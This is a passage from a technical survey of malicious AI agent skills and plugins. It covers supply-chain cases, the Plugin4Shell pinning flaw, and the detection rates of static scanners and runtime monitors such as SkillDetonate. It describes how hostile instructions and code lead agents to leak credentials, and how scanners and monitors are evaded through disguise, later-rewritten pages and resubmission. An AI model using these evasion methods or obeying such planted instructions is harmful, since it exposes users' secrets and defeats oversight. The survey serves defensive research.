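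TechRadar reported 1.7 million downloads for this family. Zenity took that figure from the directory's public counter, which adds up the installs of several skills. The trending list on 11 July showed only 46,600 installs across six of them, so most of the installs probably came after the skills had become harmful.

The same attacker published two harmful packages on PyPI, the Python package index. According to Zenity Labs, one was discovered in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills remained harmful for 22 days. This evidence comes from only one attacker, but it suggests that outsiders watch PyPI much more closely than they watch skill directories.

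A tool can also become unsafe when none of its own files change. In June 2026 the security company AIR reported testing this with a skill that helped people design a web page for their brand. The skill sent agents to setup instructions on a website that AIR controlled (The Hacker News, 2026). Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those built into skills.sh, marked the skill as safe. AIR later replaced the linked page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

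AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. The company was launching a managed skill marketplace at the time, so it had a commercial reason to make the danger look large. The weakness exists whatever the true figures are, because a scan of the skill's files can't cover a page that someone else can rewrite later. Hoppe (2026) found in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* that the skill file was still public on 23 September.

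### Pinning and Plugin4Shell

*Pinning* means allowing only one exact version of a program. The usual method relies on a *hash*, a short fingerprint that software calculates from the program's files. If anyone changes the files, the hash changes too. For `tidy_spacing`, pinning would go like this:

1. A reviewer approves version 1.0 and records its hash.
2. The harness downloads the tool and calculates the hash of the files it received.
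3. If the two hashes match, the harness may run the tool. If they differ, it refuses until someone has reviewed the new version.

Kan and colleagues recommend that agent systems tie permission to the code that someone examined, so that any change to the code cancels the permission. The hash should also cover the packages that the tool loads, since a harmful update to one of them would otherwise not cancel the permission.

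Plugin marketplaces had adopted pinning, but AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, reports that four major coding agents skipped the comparison in step 3. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin without checking that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's project could supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version.

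Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, according to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026). An attacker could therefore have replaced an installed plugin without the user doing anything. AIR built demonstrations of the attack in May and reported the flaw in June. Its figure of millions of vulnerable agents is a vendor's estimate of how many were exposed, not how many were attacked.

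| Product | Status on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix from Microsoft |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product |

The statuses come from *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that fixing the flaw takes one line of code. The flaw is serious, and Microsoft had known about it for months.

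Fixing this flaw doesn't close the tool update gap. Kan and colleagues found that ETUDE worked on newer versions of Claude Code (2.1.284) and Codex (0.159.3). A correct hash comparison protects only tools that someone has pinned. Pinning wouldn't have stopped AIR's test skill either, because the hash would have covered the skill's files but not the linked page.

### What a valid signature proves

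Developers can also sign their software to prove who published it. *Build provenance* is a record, usually signed, of the source code and the build system that produced a package. These methods answer different questions about an update to `tidy_spacing`:

| Method | What it proves | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning | The files are exactly the ones someone approved | The reviewer may have missed something harmful |
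| Signature | The holder of the publisher's key signed these files, and nobody has changed them since | The publisher may be dishonest, or a thief may have the key |
| Build provenance | The package came from a particular source and build system | The source may contain harmful code, or an attacker may have misused the build system |

None of these methods checks what the program does. If the developer of `tidy_spacing` decides to steal keys, they can sign version 1.1 as easily as version 1.0, and the build record will correctly name their project. The developer of `postmark-mcp`, which secretly copied users' emails, could also have signed it and had an accurate build record.

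This has happened to ordinary software. Kan and colleagues cite XZ Utils, a compression library included in many Linux systems. One of its maintainers spent about two years earning trust before adding a backdoor. Another attacker took over maintenance of *event-stream*, a popular JavaScript package, and then added code to steal cryptocurrency. In both cases, someone with the authority to publish the software released the harmful version.

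An honest developer can also end up signing malware. Trend Micro investigated an April 2026 attack on elementary-data, a PyPI package. The attacker triggered the project's release system, which built, signed and published a malicious package. The signature was valid, and a provenance record would probably have been accurate too, because the package did come from the project's system.

Signatures are still worth checking because they stop an attacker who can upload a file but can't use the publisher's key or release system. They could also have exposed the fake Paperclip skills, since the attacker couldn't have signed them as Paperclip's developers. But this would only work if the real developers signed their skills and the harness knew whose signature to expect.

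### The cost of delaying updates

Pinning also keeps out security fixes until someone approves them, and there are now a great many fixes. Microsoft alone fixed 1,413 flaws in October 2026, including one in Windows that attackers were already exploiting (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*).

Some fixes are also urgent. KBY Technologies' *IT Morning Briefing, 23 November 2026* (2026) reports that on Friday 20 November CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed four flaws that attackers were exploiting and gave federal agencies until the following Monday to fix them. An organisation that takes two weeks to review every update would have missed that deadline by 11 days. These flaws were in large business products, but agent tools have serious flaws too. The fix for Plugin4Shell came in an update, so anyone who had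 frozen Claude Code at an older version for safety kept the flaw.

Some organisations compromise by waiting a fixed time before they install anything new, hoping that someone else will find any problem first. A one-week wait would have kept out the two harmful PyPI packages but not the Paperclip skills, which were harmful for more than three weeks before they were removed.

How long to delay an update depends on the tool. `tidy_spacing` edits one local document and rarely needs an urgent fix, so pinning it and reviewing updates slowly would add little risk. Updates to a tool that opens web pages written by strangers need a quick review, because a known flaw in the tool could let an attacker in within days.

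### Screening updates automatically

Pinning would be less of a burden if software could approve harmless updates by itself. Kan and colleagues tested three ways to do this: comparing the new file with the old one, reading the new code, and running it in isolation.

For the comparison they used TLSH, a type of fingerprint designed so that similar files get similar fingerprints. The software calculates a distance $d$ between the fingerprints of the approved file $v_1$ and the updated file $v_2$. It blocks the update if the distance reaches a chosen threshold $t$:

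$$d(v_1, v_2) \ge t$$

The test included 40 legitimate updates, half of them small edits and half adding a feature, such as a new report format. The legitimate updates had distances from 1 to 221, and those that added a feature ranged from 173 to 221. The harmful updates had distances of 145 (the unwanted order), 156 (the credential theft) and 233 (the overwritten note).

| Threshold | Harmful updates blocked | Legitimate updates blocked |
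|---|---|---|
| 145 | 3 of 3 | 22 of 40 |
| 233 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 40 |

At a threshold of 145, the software blocks all 20 new features and two of the small edits. The unwanted order and the credential theft changed the file less than any new feature did, so any threshold that lets even one new feature through also lets both attacks through.

The original file was only 808 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph, so most additions changed a large part of it. In a larger file, a harmful change can produce a very small distance. The researchers' harmful version of one file from GitHub's MCP server had a distance of just 3, while one of 18 real past updates to MCP servers from AWS and GitHub had a distance of 233 or more. The distance measures how much of a file has changed, which is a poor guide to what the new code does.

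Reading the code worked better. The reviewer from the main experiment, now applied to updates as well, rejected 98.3% of the harmful updates in their original form and passed all 100 legitimate controls. Two other scanners failed to separate harmful packages from legitimate ones. Given three harmful and 20 legitimate packages in readable code, SkillFortify rejected all 23, which makes its perfect detection rate meaningless here, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector passed all 23.

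The third method used an adapted version of SkillDetonate, a research system that runs a tool in isolation and monitors it. It raised an alert in all 30 runs of harmful updates and in none of the 30 runs of harmless versions. However, this kind of audit can record only what a tool does during the test. Code review also has limits, since disguised versions of the harmful updates still succeeded in 85.0% of tasks despite it.

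The audits took 112.8 seconds on average and cost about 0.7 cents each in model fees, compared with 18 seconds and 0.5 cents for code review. Kan and colleagues consider this expensive for repeated checks. But the cost seems low for a tool that updates once a month and can read a company's credentials, even with ten audits on different inputs. It would be a bigger obstacle for a public registry checking every update to hundreds of thousands of tools.

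## How well do scanners find malicious code before it runs?

A *static scan* reads a tool's files without running them. If `tidy_spacing` contains code that copies the user's keys, a scan may find it even though the model never receives that code. The best scanners now catch over 90% of the malicious skills in a test. They also flag about 6% of harmless ones, which means many false alarms when nearly every skill is harmless.

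### Five kinds of scan

| Kind | Evidence it uses | Harmless code it tends to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Known signatures | Fingerprints of malware that someone has already identified | Very little |
| Suspicious patterns | Commands, function names and phrases that are common in malware | Ordinary installers, and documentation that quotes a risky command |
| Data tracing | A path through the code from something sensitive, such as a key, to a way out, such as a network connection | Tools that log in to their own service |
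| Comparison with stated purpose | Differences between a tool's description and its code | Tools with careless or incomplete descriptions |
| Language-model judgement | Whatever text the scanner gives the model | Security tools, and tools with a legitimate but risky job |

Suppose the malicious `tidy_spacing` reads `.env` and sends the contents to a stranger. A signature scan finds nothing if the code is new. A pattern scan may flag the file name and the network connection separately, and data tracing can show that the file's contents are sent over that connection. Comparing the code with the tool's description shows that tidying spaces requires neither the file nor the connection. A language model could in principle do all of these checks at once, but most of the newer products combine a model with fixed rules.

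Pattern scans sometimes flag harmless code. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, found that one scanner mistook an ordinary JavaScript function declaration for code that builds and runs other code. Another flagged the official installation command for SDKMAN, a tool for programmers, because someone might one day compromise the download site.

### The MalTool test

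Hu and colleagues tested six scanners on three collections of Python tools. The first has 1,300 standalone malicious tools, 100 for each of the study's 13 malicious behaviours. The second has 5,727 real tools, and the researchers added one harmful behaviour to each. The third has 4,846 real tools, presumed harmless, from 1,147 code repositories.

VirusTotal counted as detecting a tool if any one of its antivirus engines did. Bandit and Semgrep look for risky patterns in source code. The other three scanners are specific to agent tools and use a language model alongside fixed rules or data tracing. The paper reports results by behaviour or by type of tool, and these are the averages:

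| Scanner | Standalone malicious tools missed | Altered real tools missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| Any of the six | 26% | 8% | 66% |

Bandit also flags most harmless code, so its 14% is less good than it looks. The Tencent and AntGroup scanners each caught about 37% of the altered tools and flagged about the same share of harmless repositories, so an alert from either was almost no evidence of malicious code. This comparison is rough because the paper counts false alarms by repository, and one repository can hold several tools. Two of the researchers read 200 of the flagged "harmless" tools and found nothing explicitly malicious, so most of these alerts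 were probably false.

Cisco's scanner also caught 37% of the altered tools, but with hardly any false alarms. Its miss rate depended heavily on what the altered tool did. It missed 20% of those that sent local files to an attacker and 90% of those that harvested credentials.

The second figure is less alarming than it sounds. In this test, the code added to a credential-harvesting tool only finds and reads a `.env` file, as many legitimate tools do when they start. Other test tools only keep the processor busy or add a row to a database. A scanner that flagged all such code would be unusable. Some of the misses in the table are therefore due more to the test's design than to weaknesses in the scanners, though this explains the missed file thefts less well.

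VirusTotal's near-total failure has a simple explanation. The researchers had just created the malicious code, so no antivirus company had a signature for it.

### Why intent is hard to read from code

Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings that had led five scanners to block harmless skills. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to credentials or local data. Nearly half of these flagged normal use of a service. For example, a scanner blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, for sending its key to ClawCall, the company that issued the key.

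Code that steals a key could look almost identical, since it also reads the key and sends it to a server. The difference is whether the recipient is entitled to the key, which a scanner can't determine from the code without knowing who runs the server and what the user has agreed to. Guo and colleagues similarly conclude that whether a skill is malicious usually depends on whether its advertised task justifies its actions.

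Stricter rules can block many harmless skills and still miss many malicious ones. In Yang and colleagues' study, a rule that reports undeclared network access flagged 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of harmless ones.

A scanner's measured performance can vary widely with the alert threshold, as it did for Cisco's separate scanner for skills. Yang and colleagues counted only serious findings, and the scanner's fixed rules caught 36% of malicious skills and blocked 12% of harmless ones. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) counted any alert, and the scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. The two studies used different skills, but the threshold probably explains much of the gap. In the second study, adding a small language model made the scanner flag 40 of the 60 harmless skills and catch fewer malicious ones.

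### Asking a language model

Larger models help more. Yang and colleagues ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, using three different models. They summarise each result as an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of malicious skills caught):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Scanners that used only fixed rules scored between 0.139 and 0.771, where 1 is perfect, and those with a language model scored between 0.793 and 0.943. The best was skill-vetter, a set of auditing instructions for a coding agent, running on the open model Qwen3.6. It missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones.

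In 64% to 90% of their misses, depending on the scanner, the model-based scanners found the attack but still let it through. Some rated the problem as too minor to block the skill. Others concluded that the skill was acceptable despite the problem, for instance by advising the user to install it after removing the dangerous part.

The scanners' verdicts were also unstable. Across three runs on the same skills, Tencent's scanner changed its verdict on 64.3% of one real-world set, and skill-vetter did so on 33.3%. The overall scores barely changed, so a published accuracy figure can hide this instability. An attacker whose skill is rejected might get it accepted by submitting it again unchanged.

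Yang and colleagues reduced skill-vetter's errors by rewriting its prompt to address the failures they had found. When they tested it on new skills, the new prompt improved the F1 score in eight of nine settings. In one test with GPT-5.4, false alarms fell from about 66 to 9 out of 150, and misses fell from about 11 to 6.

### A detector based on attention

Having a capable model read every skill in full is expensive, and the model can miss a short harmful passage in pages of ordinary text. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) uses a small model to choose what the larger one reads.

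Their method relies on *attention*, the set of weights that determines how much each piece of text influences a language model's processing of another. A harmful instruction can work only if the model that reads it gives it some weight. The detector works in four steps:

1. It splits the skill into passages, such as paragraphs, list items and blocks of code.
2. A very small model, with half a billion parameters, reads the whole skill followed by a request to understand its instructions.
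3. The detector scores each passage by the attention it received and keeps the top five.
4. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judges each of the five with a little surrounding text. If the worst score passes a threshold, the detector flags the skill.

For step 3, take one token $i$ of the skill (a word or part of one). It receives an attention weight from every token of the closing request, in every attention head of the small model's last four layers. Call these $n$ weights $w_{i1}, \dots, w_{in}$. The detector averages them, then adds up the averages for all tokens in passage $s$:

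$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{i \in s} \frac{w_{i1} + w_{i2} + \dots + w_{in}}{n}$$

The laboratory test used a normalised version of this score on 141 skills, 21 of them malicious. The detector caught 11 of the 21 and raised no false alarms. The harmful passage ranked among the top five passages in 18 of the 21, so most of the misses were errors by the larger model. The test included only 120 harmless skills, so a detector with a false-alarm rate of about 2% could still have raised none.

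The researchers then scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces for about $34. Two of them reviewed 359 skills that the detector or a full reading by the same larger model had flagged. They agreed that 131 were malicious, 80 were offensive security tools and 27 were false alarms. The other 121 remained in dispute.

The paper reports a precision of 83%, excluding security tools and disputed cases. If none of those counts as malicious, precision is 36%. The true value depends on how one classifies the 121 skills that two security specialists couldn't agree on. Their disagreement suggests how hard it is to judge intent.

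The attention step seemed to help with disguised attacks. Of 82 malicious skills that posed as something useful, the detector found 68 and the full reading found 37. Nobody reviewed the skills that neither method flagged, so the number they both missed is unknown. Etteib and colleagues report that the detector far outperformed the scanners from NVIDIA and Cisco, but the comparison used skills drawn from the flagged set, which favours their method.

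The detector's main limitation here is that it is designed to find harmful instructions, and malicious code is largely outside its stated scope. An instruction works only if a model reads it, but the code in `tidy_spacing` runs either way. The detector also checks each skill alone, so it may pass a harmless-looking skill that tells the agent to install a malicious one.

### SkillLite

Some organisations don't want to send private code to an outside AI company, and a small model on their own machine is a poor auditor. When Ou and colleagues simply asked the compact model Gemma4:e4b to judge real malicious skills, it missed 96% of them. Their system, SkillLite, gives the same model much less to work out for itself:

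1. Fixed rules search all the skill's files for sensitive actions, such as reading credentials, opening connections or hiding code.
2. The model reads the skill's main instruction file and lists the abilities that its stated purpose requires.
3. The system puts each finding together with the surrounding code and the list of expected abilities.
4. The model decides whether the purpose explains the findings, considering them in combination as well as singly.

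For `tidy_spacing`, step 2 should list reading and writing a document. If step 1 has found code that reads `.env` and opens a connection, the model only has to detect that neither action is on the list.

| Test set | Malicious | Harmless | Missed | Harmless skills flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | 3,944 | 4,000 | 13.2% | 5.1% | 0.905 |
| SkillTrustBench | 2,863 | 1,643 | 3.9% | 5.0% | 0.966 |
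| Skills from public registries | 157 | 299 | 26.3% | 4.8% | 0.807 |

The third row is the most relevant to real use, and the 157 malicious skills come from the survey of 98,380. SkillLite missed a quarter of them, a large improvement on 96%. Tencent's scanner, running on the same small model, missed 12.7% but flagged 16.7% of the harmless skills and took almost five times as long. The comparison shows that SkillLite makes better use of a small model, but not that it beats the other scanners when they run on a large one.

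Some of the misses may be disagreements about whether a skill is malicious. Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 skills and confirmed only 95 as malicious, judging 34 to be harmless and the rest risky or unclear. By that stricter standard, the share of malicious skills in the survey would be about 0.1% instead of 0.16%.

Ou and colleagues found that the remaining errors mainly involved attacks whose actions seemed to fit the skill's stated purpose. A malicious backup tool, for example, would be expected to read and upload files. On the real skills, F1 fell from 0.925 for packages written in one programming language to 0.471 for those written in several. SkillLite never runs the code, so it can't detect behaviour that appears only at run time.

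### Code the scanner doesn't have

Hu and colleagues note that static analysis can't be used on a tool whose code is out of reach, such as one on a remote MCP server. A scanner can check only the tool's definition, which consists of its name, description and inputs. In *MCP Tools*, Beretta, Carlock and Pease show how to ask a language model to look for malicious signs in such definitions, and they describe this as a demonstration, not a finished defence. The method can catch a hostile description, but it could miss a remote `tidy_spacing` tool that keeps a copy of every document if its description looks honest.

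Content that a tool fetches later causes the same problem, as AIR's test skill demonstrated when the company replaced the page it linked to.

Scanners are inconsistent in how they treat content they cannot inspect. In Yang and colleagues' study, skill-vetter missed 177 harmful skills. In 92 of those cases, it detected harmful instructions but passed the skill because its files contained no code to carry them out. Some of those instructions told the user to run a script from elsewhere. In other cases, scanners blocked harmless skills because part of the content was missing or too long to check. A third verdict, "could not inspect", would be more accurate than a pass or a block.

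### The case for scanning anyway

The small share of malicious skills makes even a good scanner noisy. Take a registry of 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious, and apply skill-vetter's best result:

$$0.93 \times 160 \approx 149 \text{ caught}, \qquad 0.063 \times 99{,}840 \approx 6{,}290 \text{ false alarms}$$

Only about one alarm in 43 would be real. A registry could have staff review 6,400 alarms, but users shown them as warnings would soon stop reading them. NVIDIA's scanner already raises alarms much more often than this, advising against installing 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub, according to Yang and colleagues.

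Still, the scan reduces 100,000 skills to 6,400 while keeping most of the malicious ones. At Yang and colleagues' prices, checking all 100,000 with skill-vetter would cost only about $116 on Qwen3.6. On GPT-5.4, it would cost about $50,000 and give worse results. Three of the four rule-based scans took four seconds or less per skill.

Scanning also works well against criminals who reuse their malware, and most of them do. Guo and colleagues found that VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 skills that real attackers had published, but only 21.6% of their full benchmark, which consists mostly of newly generated attacks. It wrongly flagged just four of 4,000 harmless skills. The 87.9% detection rate and the low false-alarm rate probably both overstate VirusTotal's accuracy. Many of the attackers' skills had already appeared in public reports, which gave antivirus companies time to add them, and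 the harmless skills had passed ClawHub's own screening, which includes VirusTotal. Protection is weaker than the 87.9% figure suggests for the first victims of a new campaign and stronger for later ones.

A registry can scan every submission, which human reviewers could not do. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that each of ClawHub's three scanners had a usable result for at least 97% of its 65,175 listings. But the scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. For the study, two people also reviewed 180 skills and marked any that deserved a closer look, a broader standard than malice. Each scanner had flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills these reviewers would flag. The reviewers would also have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged, so a clean result on ClawHub is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

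Yang and colleagues still list no scanner for skills.rest or for skillsmp, which now indexes over four million skill files. A signature check would be an easy first step for both.

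## What does monitoring a running tool reveal?

A tool's author can disguise its code, but the tool still can't open a file, start a program or connect to the internet without asking the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. Each such request is a *system call*, and the kernel can record it regardless of how the code looks. In this invented record, the malicious `tidy_spacing` does its job and also steals a key:

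| Time | System event | Needed to tidy the document? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:12.10 | Opens `report.txt` | Yes |
| 10:02:12.12 | Opens `.env` | No |
| 10:02:12.15 | Writes `report.txt` | Yes |
| 10:02:12.18 | Connects to an unknown address and sends 2 kilobytes | No |

A clean version of the tool would leave only the first and third rows. The record therefore differs between the two versions even when the tool's output is the same, so Xu and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to someone who has the record.

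Most computers can already collect such records. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) lists the standard methods, including the audit system and *eBPF* on Linux, and Event Tracing for Windows. With eBPF, an administrator can attach small monitoring programs to kernel events without changing the kernel or the tool. Analysts often turn the records into a *provenance graph*. The graph's points are processes and files, and its links show which process started another or used a file (*Minos*, 2026).

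The record has a gap, however. It proves that the tool opened `.env` and later sent something, but not that it sent the key.

### How much system records add

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, made two records of each of 4,047 agent sessions. The application record contained the list of tools, the user's prompt and the conversation. The system record contained the tool processes' system calls, about 3,500 events per session. Some sessions were harmless, and the others included one of 17 kinds of attack. Some attacks used real MCP servers that the researchers had tampered with.

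The researchers gave ten detectors one record or both. They scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen malicious session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These are averages across the ten detectors:

| Attack | Application record | System record | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent theft through log files | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
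| Direct reading of credentials | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Instructions in retrieved documents | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |

In the silent thefts, a tool read credentials and wrote them to a log, and neither step appeared in the conversation. The attacks through retrieved documents changed only text and caused no distinctive system calls. A company worried about both prompt injection and malicious code needs to record the conversation and the tools' system calls.

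A small language model trained on summaries of the system calls caught 98.1% of attacks from the tampered MCP servers and flagged 2.6% of sessions in which no attack took effect. Cisco's scanner, using only fixed rules on the servers' tool lists, caught 15.9% of attacks and flagged 16.3% of the sessions without an effective attack. The scanner had little chance of catching most attacks because 52 of the 82 malicious versions left the tool list unchanged.

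The 98.1% is probably too high for new attacks. The model had trained on the same kinds of attack, and its summaries included network addresses. For safety, the researchers had used reserved addresses that no real attacker would use, which may have made the attacks easier to detect. In a separate test on families of attack that were absent from training, hiding the addresses and the names of temporary files reduced the model's AUROC from 0.922 to 0.759, even after retraining.

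General-purpose rules did far worse. When King and colleagues applied the default rules of Falco, a widely used open-source monitor, the rules flagged every session, harmless or malicious. The rule that detects a new command shell fired in 99.3% of harmless sessions and 99.2% of malicious ones. Falco's default rules are designed for servers, where a new shell is unusual, but a coding agent routinely starts them.

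### How SkillDetonate follows a secret

SkillDetonate, which Kan and colleagues adapted to check tool updates, looks for evidence that a secret has actually left the computer. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, designed it to test a skill once, before anyone installs it:

1. An ordinary agent uses the skill inside an isolated container, while eBPF records the system calls.
2. When anything in the container tries to read a sensitive file, such as `.env`, SkillDetonate returns a marker like `#data1` instead of the real contents.
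3. SkillDetonate follows the marked data from process to file and from file to process.
4. It also follows the data through the model's context. The model has only ever received `#data1`, so if that marker turns up in a later command, the data must have come from the sensitive file.
5. It compares the events with two rules. Marked data may go only to approved network addresses, and the skill may write only to approved folders. Installing or running a program from an untrusted source also breaks the second rule.

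Skills can write new instructions for the agent while they run. SkillDetonate also gives those instructions to the agent, so the test covers them.

The tracking between files and processes in step 3 is simple to write down. Let $T$ be 1 for anything marked and 0 for anything else. When process $p$ reads file $f$, or writes to it, the marks change as follows:

$$\text{read:}\quad T(p) \leftarrow \max\{T(p),\, T(f)\}$$

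$$\text{write:}\quad T(f) \leftarrow \max\{T(f),\, T(p)\}$$

A process that reads a marked file becomes marked, and so does every file it writes afterwards. This works even if the process compresses or encrypts the data, because the mark depends on which processes read and wrote which files, not on their contents. The method also marks some files unnecessarily, such as an unrelated report written by a process that has already read `.env`.

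When the malicious `tidy_spacing` runs, its process opens `.env` and receives a marker. Its connection to an unknown address then breaks the first rule. A legitimate tool that sends its own key to its own service would also break that rule unless the service is on the approved list. Someone still has to decide who is entitled to each key, which is also hard to determine with static scanners.

### What SkillDetonate caught

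Ji and colleagues tested it on SkillJect, a benchmark of malicious skills, and on 622 real malicious skills from Guo and colleagues' collection. They also changed the skills' appearance in two ways without changing what the skills did.

| Test set | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillJect, original | 98.0% | 2% |
| SkillJect, first changed version | 96.7% | 4% |
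| SkillJect, second changed version | 95.3% | 0% |
| Average of these three | 96.7% | 2.0% |
| SkillJect, changed by another team's method | 89.3% | Not reported |
| Real skills, average of three versions | 87.3% | Not reported |

The paper gives SkillDetonate's detection rate on SkillJect as 97% in some places and 95% in others. Both are correct. The first is the average of three versions, and the second includes the further test set:

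$$\frac{98.0 + 96.7 + 95.3 + 89.3}{4} \approx 94.8\%$$

Cisco's skill scanner, which classifies a skill by its files, caught 98.6% of the real malicious skills in their original form but only about 10% after their appearance had changed.

Data tracking mainly prevents false alarms. Without it, SkillDetonate still caught 95.8% of the malicious skills, but its false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%, because a harmless skill that reads a key and opens a connection looked the same as one that steals the key. Following new instructions matters more for detection, which fell from 96.7% to 74.7% when SkillDetonate did not follow them.

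The 2% false-alarm rate comes from only three false alarms in 150 tests, which used three versions of the same 50 harmless skills. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 6%.

The 87.3% detection rate also needs some caution. Ji and colleagues left out 81 of the 703 real skills in the collection because they couldn't reproduce their effects in a single Linux sandbox. They treat the result as a lower bound, but leaving out skills that the sandbox can't run seems more likely to raise it. If all 81 count as misses, the rate is about 77%. Most of the skills also came from two accounts.

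### Why most alarms are still false

Take the same registry as for the static scans, with 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious. With 97% detection and 2% false positives, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.97 \times 160}{0.97 \times 160 + 0.02 \times 99{,}840} \approx \frac{155}{155 + 1{,}997} \approx 7\%.$$

About one alarm in 14 is real, compared with one in 43 for the best static scanner in Yang and colleagues' tests. Reviewers would still spend most of their time on harmless skills.

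The false-positive rate affects this share far more than the detection rate does:

| Detection | False positives | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2% | 155 | 1,997 | 7.2% |
| 87.3%, as on real skills | 2% | 140 | 1,997 | 6.5% |
| 95.8%, without data tracking | 16% | 153 | 15,974 | 1.0% |
| 97%, hypothetical | 0.2% | 155 | 200 | 44% |

For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.16%. To show with 95% confidence that an auditor's rate is that low, researchers would have to test roughly 1,900 harmless skills without a single false alarm, so a test of fifty is far too small.

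Running every skill would also be slow. SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner, so auditing 100,000 skills one after another would take 177 days. A registry could run many audits at once or audit only the skills that a static scan has flagged. Yang and colleagues' best scanner would flag about 6,440 skills, which would take 11 days to audit. If the two methods make unrelated mistakes, the audit would then raise about 144 true alarms and 126 false ones.

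That estimate is optimistic. Static scanners often flag harmless skills because they handle credentials, and these skills are probably more likely than average to trigger the audit too. More seriously, anything the scan misses never reaches the audit. Ji and colleagues recommend scanning as a lightweight first filter, but their results show how easily a disguised skill can get past it. A registry could reduce this risk by also auditing its most popular skills and a random sample of the rest.

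### Behaviour that doesn't occur during the test

An audit can detect only what happens while it is running. In most of the cases where SkillDetonate missed a real malicious skill, the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't act on it. Other skills needed a server that had since closed or an account the test didn't provide. A few ran past the 900-second limit.

Malicious code is easier to trigger than malicious instructions. Guo and colleagues generated malicious skills for their benchmark and had a real coding agent run each one under system-call monitoring. The intended harm occurred in 94.5% of the skills with malicious code but in only 75.8% of those with malicious instructions. Some attacks may have failed because they were badly made, but the gap suggests that a single test run is more likely to expose malicious code than malicious instructions.

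Repeating the test helps in some cases. If the harmful behaviour occurs in each run with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If each run has a probability $p = 0.3$ of revealing the behaviour, five runs will reveal it 83% of the time. But if the behaviour depends on something the test never provides, $p$ is 0 and more runs will not help. More realistic test environments and more varied requests would raise $p$ for some skills. Ji and colleagues accept that no audit is guaranteed to reveal everything a skill might do.

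The audit would probably miss some thefts even if they happened while it was running. The emails that `postmark-mcp` copied didn't come from a sensitive file, and Postmark would have been on the approved list, so neither rule would have applied. When an MCP server is remote, the user's computer can record only the connection to it.

### Linking system events to tool calls

Monitoring a tool in daily use can catch behaviour that a test didn't trigger. But a working computer runs many programs at once, so an investigator must first find out which events the agent caused. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* notes that operating systems don't automatically link events to the agent that caused them.

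*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system that combines three clues to link a model's replies to system events. It records which process started which, looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and matches file names, commands and web addresses in the reply with those in the system calls. In one test, a web page tricked an agent into sending out a system file. The monitor reduced 521 events to 37, and a second language model then correctly identified the attack.

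Matching the names in a tool call to the events that follow could be especially useful for detecting malicious tools. If a call to `tidy_spacing` names `report.txt`, opening that file matches the call, but opening `.env` does not. An unmatched event gives an investigator a place to start, though it doesn't prove theft, because most tools also open their own program files.

Timing and process history fail to link a harmful action to the exchange that caused it when the action comes much later, as with the scheduled job in *AgentLoupe*'s example. AgentLoupe labels each exchange with the model and passes the label to the processes, files and network connections that the exchange affects. The label stays on a file after the agent has closed, so a program that runs the file an hour later picks it up. AgentLoupe traced delayed actions to the right exchange in both of its case studies, but two cases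 are too few to judge its accuracy. Its developers haven't yet measured how often labels spread too far or get lost.

Agent-Warden, the system in Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, also follows marks between processes and files, but it doesn't try to link them to a particular prompt. All three systems run on Linux without changes to the agent, and they slow it down only a little:

| System | What it follows | Extra running time |
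|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Process history, timing and matching names | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| AgentLoupe | Labels on processes, files and connections | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | Marks on processes and files | 0.2% to 3.5% |

The researchers used different machines and tasks, so small differences between the rows mean little. Most users would accept slowdowns of this size, and speed is not the main obstacle to monitoring agents.

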